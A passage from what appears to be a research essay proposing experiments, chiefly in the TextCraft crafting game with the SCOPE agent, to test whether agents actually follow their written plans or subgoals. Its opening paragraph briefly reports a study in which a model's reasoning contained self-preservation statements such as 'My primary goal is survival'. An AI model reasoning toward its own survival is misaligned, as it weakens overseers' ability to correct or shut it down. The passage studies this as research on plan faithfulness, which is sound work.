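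So the choice of wrong item matters when editing plans. A language model might well write "six oak planks" in a plan for a birch trapdoor, and might then act on that mistake. It would be much less likely to write "six string", and finding those words in its plan would be good reason to recheck the recipe.

Deleting text has a similar problem, because the model may write it again. An agent that succeeds after its plan is deleted may have rewritten the plan. Macar and colleagues therefore resampled repeatedly until a sentence's content no longer appeared anywhere in the reasoning. Statements about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", disappeared after one to four rounds, and removing them made almost no difference to the decision. Sentences that set out a plan were harder to remove, and removing them had a larger effect. With a single deletion, every kind of sentence had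 looked about equally important.

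## How should a stronger test be designed?

SCOPE is a convenient agent for a stronger test. It has only 11 million parameters and needs a language model just once, so training dozens of versions is practical. The design proposed below, for TextCraft or a similar game, combines methods from published experiments, but its predictions are untested.

The proposal changes SCOPE so that the employee always receives the final item as a separate input, and the experimenter never renames that item. In Lu and colleagues' original design, the employee learns its target only from its subgoals, so removing the subgoals would also remove the task.

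The experimenter also trains one manager on correct subgoals, freezes it and uses it throughout. A filter changes each subgoal on its way to the employee but keeps the original, so the completion check can test for either item. (Wrong names could also harm a manager that trains on them, so it would be worth repeating the original experiment alongside this one.)

### Six versions of the subgoals

The experiment has six versions, or arms, that differ in what the employee reads and what the check tests for. In each arm, a new employee trains in SCOPE's usual way and then plays with the same kind of subgoals it trained on. For example, if the task is to make a birch trapdoor, the manager might propose six birch planks as a subgoal.

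The table shows how two idealised agents should behave. A plan-driven agent pursues whatever item is named in its subgoal. A reward-driven agent does whatever the completion check rewarded in training. A third kind, a plan-ignoring agent, works from the recipes and the final item, so it should do equally well in all six arms.

| Arm | Employee reads | Check tests for | Plan-driven employee | Reward-driven employee |
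|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct subgoals | Six birch planks | Planks | Makes planks | Makes planks |
| No subgoals | Nothing | Final item only | Succeeds less often, for lack of guidance | Succeeds less often, for lack of early rewards |
| Placeholder | A fixed dummy phrase of equal length | Planks | Does about as well as with no subgoals | Makes planks |
| Subgoal from another episode | One red dye | Planks | Makes dye and usually fails | Makes planks |
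| Remapped names | Six iron ingots | Ingots | Collects ingots and usually fails | Collects ingots and usually fails |
| Remapped names and check | Six iron ingots | Planks | Collects ingots and usually fails | Makes planks |

The "remapped names" arm is closest to Lu and colleagues' experiment, but it can't distinguish the first two employees because both collect ingots. Remapping the check as well distinguishes them, because the reward then matches the original plan. Real employees will probably be mixtures, with success rates in between.

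The placeholder shows how much an employee gains from the rewards and from having uninformative text in the subgoal's place. Mehta and Datta recommend similar controls for experiments that delete a plan: filler of the same length, shuffled plans and paraphrases. *Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) used a related control in Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. Some agents received true facts about the puzzle, while others received a statement of the same form with random legal values for the details.

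Subgoals from another episode should come from a task with the same crafting depth and number of subgoals. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of matching in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*. They trained small language models on school-style maths, using worked solutions to the wrong problems. The models answered 81.7% of problems correctly when the solutions came from random problems, and 81.4% when they had the right number of operations. Matching made little difference there, but it could matter more in a game with a step limit.

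Those averages hide a large difference between easy and hard problems. On problems with fifteen operations, the model trained on random solutions scored 19.9%, while a model trained on correct solutions scored 98.8%. Always answering zero would score about 15%. An experimenter using TextCraft should likewise report results separately for each crafting depth, because an average over mostly short tasks could make wrong subgoals look harmless.

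### Crossing training with run time

In the six arms, employees train and play with the same kind of subgoals, so a low score could come from either training or play. To separate their effects, the experimenter can run each trained employee with both correct and remapped subgoals.

| Subgoals in training | Plays with "six birch planks" | Plays with "six iron ingots" |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Makes planks, as in ordinary play | Collects ingots if plan-driven or reward-driven, makes planks if plan-ignoring |
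| Remapped names | Makes planks unless training has damaged its skills | Collects ingots if plan-driven or reward-driven, makes planks if plan-ignoring |
| Remapped names and check | Makes planks if plan-driven or plan-ignoring, but goes for another item if it has learned the new names as a code | Collects ingots if plan-driven, makes planks if reward-driven or plan-ignoring |

Each agent is tested with both correct and remapped subgoals, so training can't explain a difference between its two results. If an agent trained on remapped names does well with correct subgoals, its failures with remapped ones came mainly from the subgoals. If it fails with both, the training probably caused the failures. An agent that succeeds with remapped names and fails with correct ones has learned to treat the remapped names as a code for the right items.

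The manager should regain control after a fixed number of steps, whatever the employee has collected. Otherwise, an employee that makes planks when told to get ingots might fail only because it never collects the ingots needed to return control to the manager.

Two robot experiments show the value of varying subtasks separately in training and at run time. *$\pi_{0.5}$* (2025) describes a robot model that writes a short subtask and then acts on it. The model did best with subtasks both in training and at run time. A version with subtasks only in training came second, and one that never had them did significantly worse. Much of the benefit therefore came from training.

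*Hybrid Training for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) trained a robot model that can act directly or write out its thoughts first. The model did about equally well either way, but it did better when the researchers replaced some of its thoughts with correct ones from a program that had information about the task. So the model could use a good plan, even though its own thoughts added little.

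### Choosing the wrong names

*AgentGym* counts 544 target items in TextCraft, so there are plenty of replacements to choose from. A replacement should appear in the training subgoals about as often as the item it replaces. If "banner", a rare word, replaced "planks", the model that carries out the subgoals might fail because it has rarely seen that word in training.

The experimenter should also test obtainable and unobtainable replacements separately. An employee that follows the subgoal "six iron ingots" can collect them with one command. If the subgoal names a lantern and the game's list has no recipe for one, the same employee may keep trying until it runs out of steps. Any drop in success rate from obtainable to unobtainable items would show how much harm comes from getting stuck. *Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* similarly separates blocked subgoals from feasible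 ones. It scores whether an agent hands a blocked subgoal back to the planner, and whether its first step makes progress on a feasible one.

The experimenter should try the commands in the game to find out which items are obtainable. Prasad and colleagues' rule is that the player can collect only items that have no recipe. But in one recording that Lu and colleagues print, the player crafts spruce planks from a recipe and, two steps later, collects four spruce planks directly.

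The replacement name must also refer to an item that is wrong for the task. A rule that never maps a name to itself prevents accidental exact matches like those in the robot subgoal swap, but replacing birch planks with oak planks could still leave the plan correct, because some TextCraft recipes accept any kind of plank. The filter should therefore exclude interchangeable items, anything else the task requires and anything the player already holds.

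Even a simple replacement rule can leave some names unchanged. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested robot models on instructions such as "pick up the ketchup and place it in the basket". In one condition, they used a list of 45 words to find the object names and replace them with random nouns. The list includes "basket" but not "ketchup". Five of the ten grocery items in that set of tasks have names with no word on the list, so by the published procedure those names stayed in the instructions.

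One model, π0.5, still completed 96.6% of the original tasks in this condition, compared with 98.2% under normal instructions, perhaps partly because many instructions still named the right object. An experimenter should read a sample of the altered subgoals and also run the whole procedure with every name replaced by itself to check that nothing else changes.

### Does the agent go for the ingots?

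The main outcome should be how often the employee follows a subgoal that names the wrong item. The experimenter takes a recorded state in which the player holds two birch logs, gives the employee "six iron ingots" instead of "six birch planks", and records which item it pursues first. A command to get ingots counts as pursuing them, even if it fails. If the wrong item needs crafting, collecting an ingredient that only that item requires also counts.

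An employee might collect ingots without being told to, so the rate needs a baseline from the same states with the correct subgoal:

$$F = P(\text{goes for ingots} \mid \text{told ingots}) - P(\text{goes for ingots} \mid \text{told planks})$$

The table shows invented results for three employees that receive the wrong subgoal in 100 games.

| Employee | Goes for ingots | Goes for planks | Does neither | Completes the task |
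|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the wrong plan | 90 | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| Is confused | 5 | 15 | 80 | 2 |
| Ignores the plan | 3 | 87 | 10 | 55 |

The first two employees have the same success rate, but their values of F differ. If each goes for ingots in three games out of 100 when told to make planks, F is 0.87 for the employee who follows the wrong plan and 0.02 for the confused one. Only the first has been misled in the sense Lu and colleagues suggest. The confused employee may be issuing invalid commands or collecting items at random.

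Jiang and colleagues' results show how misleading a success rate can be without this measure. When they asked robots to pick up a different object in a familiar scene, π0.5 completed the new task in 11.5% of simulated trials. The robot went for the original object in 86.5% of trials and for the newly named object in only 13.0%, and it completed the original task in 69.5%. With the success rate alone, this behavior could be mistaken for confusion.

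The opposite mistake is also possible. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) counted how often a robot's gripper touched the object named in a new instruction, whether or not it finished the task. In one set of tasks, the model π0 touched the named object in 70.9% of trials but succeeded in only 34.4%. It also touched the object from its training task in 37.1%. The two contact rates total more than 100%, so the robot must have touched both objects in some trials. Recording only the first item an employee pursues would avoid this overlap.

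How often an agent follows an instruction also depends on what else it could do. When Fang and colleagues removed the training-task object from the scene, the average rate of contact with the named object across three models rose from 39.0% to 64.4%. In TextCraft, an employee may be more likely to follow the instruction "six iron ingots" when its inventory is empty than when it holds two logs and a plank recipe is in view. The experimenter should test both situations.

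Even if the agent usually follows its subgoals, that doesn't show it needs correct ones. It might reliably follow wrong subgoals and still do well without any, so the experiment also needs an arm with no subgoals.

### How many draws of names?

Suppose that success varies between draws of replacement names with a standard deviation of 0.08. This figure is an assumption, because Lu and colleagues' single draw at each remapping rate can't provide an estimate. With D draws and E episodes per draw, the standard error of the average success rate S is

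$$\sqrt{\frac{0.08^2}{D} + \frac{S(1-S)}{D \times E}}$$

The table gives the error when S is 0.09, as it was for SCOPE with a quarter of the names replaced.

| Draws | Episodes per draw | Total episodes | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.081 |
| 1 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 0.080 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 0.027 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.025 |

With one draw, the error stays at about 0.08 however many episodes the agent plays. Ten draws reduce it to about 0.025, and most of that reduction remains even if the total number of episodes stays at 1,000. Lu and colleagues' remapped agent scored 0.19 below the agent without subgoals. Under this assumption, that gap is 2.4 standard errors with one draw and more than seven with ten, ignoring any error in the score of the agent without subgoals.

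Each draw in a training arm requires training a new employee, so the 0.08 would include luck in training. Draws at run time take much less computation, because one employee can play with hundreds of them. The experimenter would still need several employees, since hundreds of draws with one employee can't show whether that employee is typical. Using the same draws in both remapped arms would also let the experimenter compare the arms draw by draw, which should cancel some of the variation.

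When calculating confidence intervals, the experimenter should resample whole draws, not individual episodes. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026), which tests predictions of how an agent's goals change, similarly groups its results by agent and random seed. Resampling requires a record of every episode. Mehta and Datta could not report standard errors for their context-deletion experiment because they had only the totals.

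### Counting wrong names and fixing predictions

At the same remapping rate, one plan can stay intact while another gets four wrong names. Since errors compound over a task, a stronger test should plot success against the number of wrong names in each episode, with separate curves for plans of different lengths.

Plans with no wrong names are especially useful. At a remapping rate of 0.25, with the final item spared, about 56% of three-name plans and 24% of six-name plans would have no wrong names, averaged over draws. If an employee trained at that rate fails more often on these plans than an ordinary employee does, the wrong names in other games must have damaged its training. If the two do equally well, the damage comes from the wrong names in the current plan.

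The experimenter should write down how to interpret the results before seeing them. For example, if the success rate is within 0.05 of the correct arm's when the check shares the new names, that would count as evidence that the mismatch with the check caused the collapse. A value of F above 0.5 in an agent trained on correct subgoals would mean that it usually follows wrong ones. These thresholds are arbitrary, but fixing them in advance prevents the experimenter from choosing ones that suit the results.

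The predictions should allow for mixed results. *Subgoal-swap results* used a table of possible outcomes and decisions that was fixed in advance. The actual result matched none of the table's clear-cut outcomes, but the developer had planned for this and recorded a mixed result without changing course.

### Plans that are never written down

Changing the subgoals can't show whether the employee relies on a plan that exists only inside its network. An employee that ignores "six iron ingots" and makes a trapdoor may have learned the sequence of logs, planks and trapdoor from the recordings. Its following rate would be near zero even if it depended heavily on that sequence.

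To show that the employee uses the sequence, an experimenter would have to change it inside the network and see whether the employee's actions changed too. Reading the sequence from the network's internal numbers would not be enough. Jiang and colleagues could accurately identify the newly requested object from the internal states of robot models that kept reaching for the old one. Okcu and colleagues tried to redirect a maze agent by changing its internal plan, but their attempts mostly failed.
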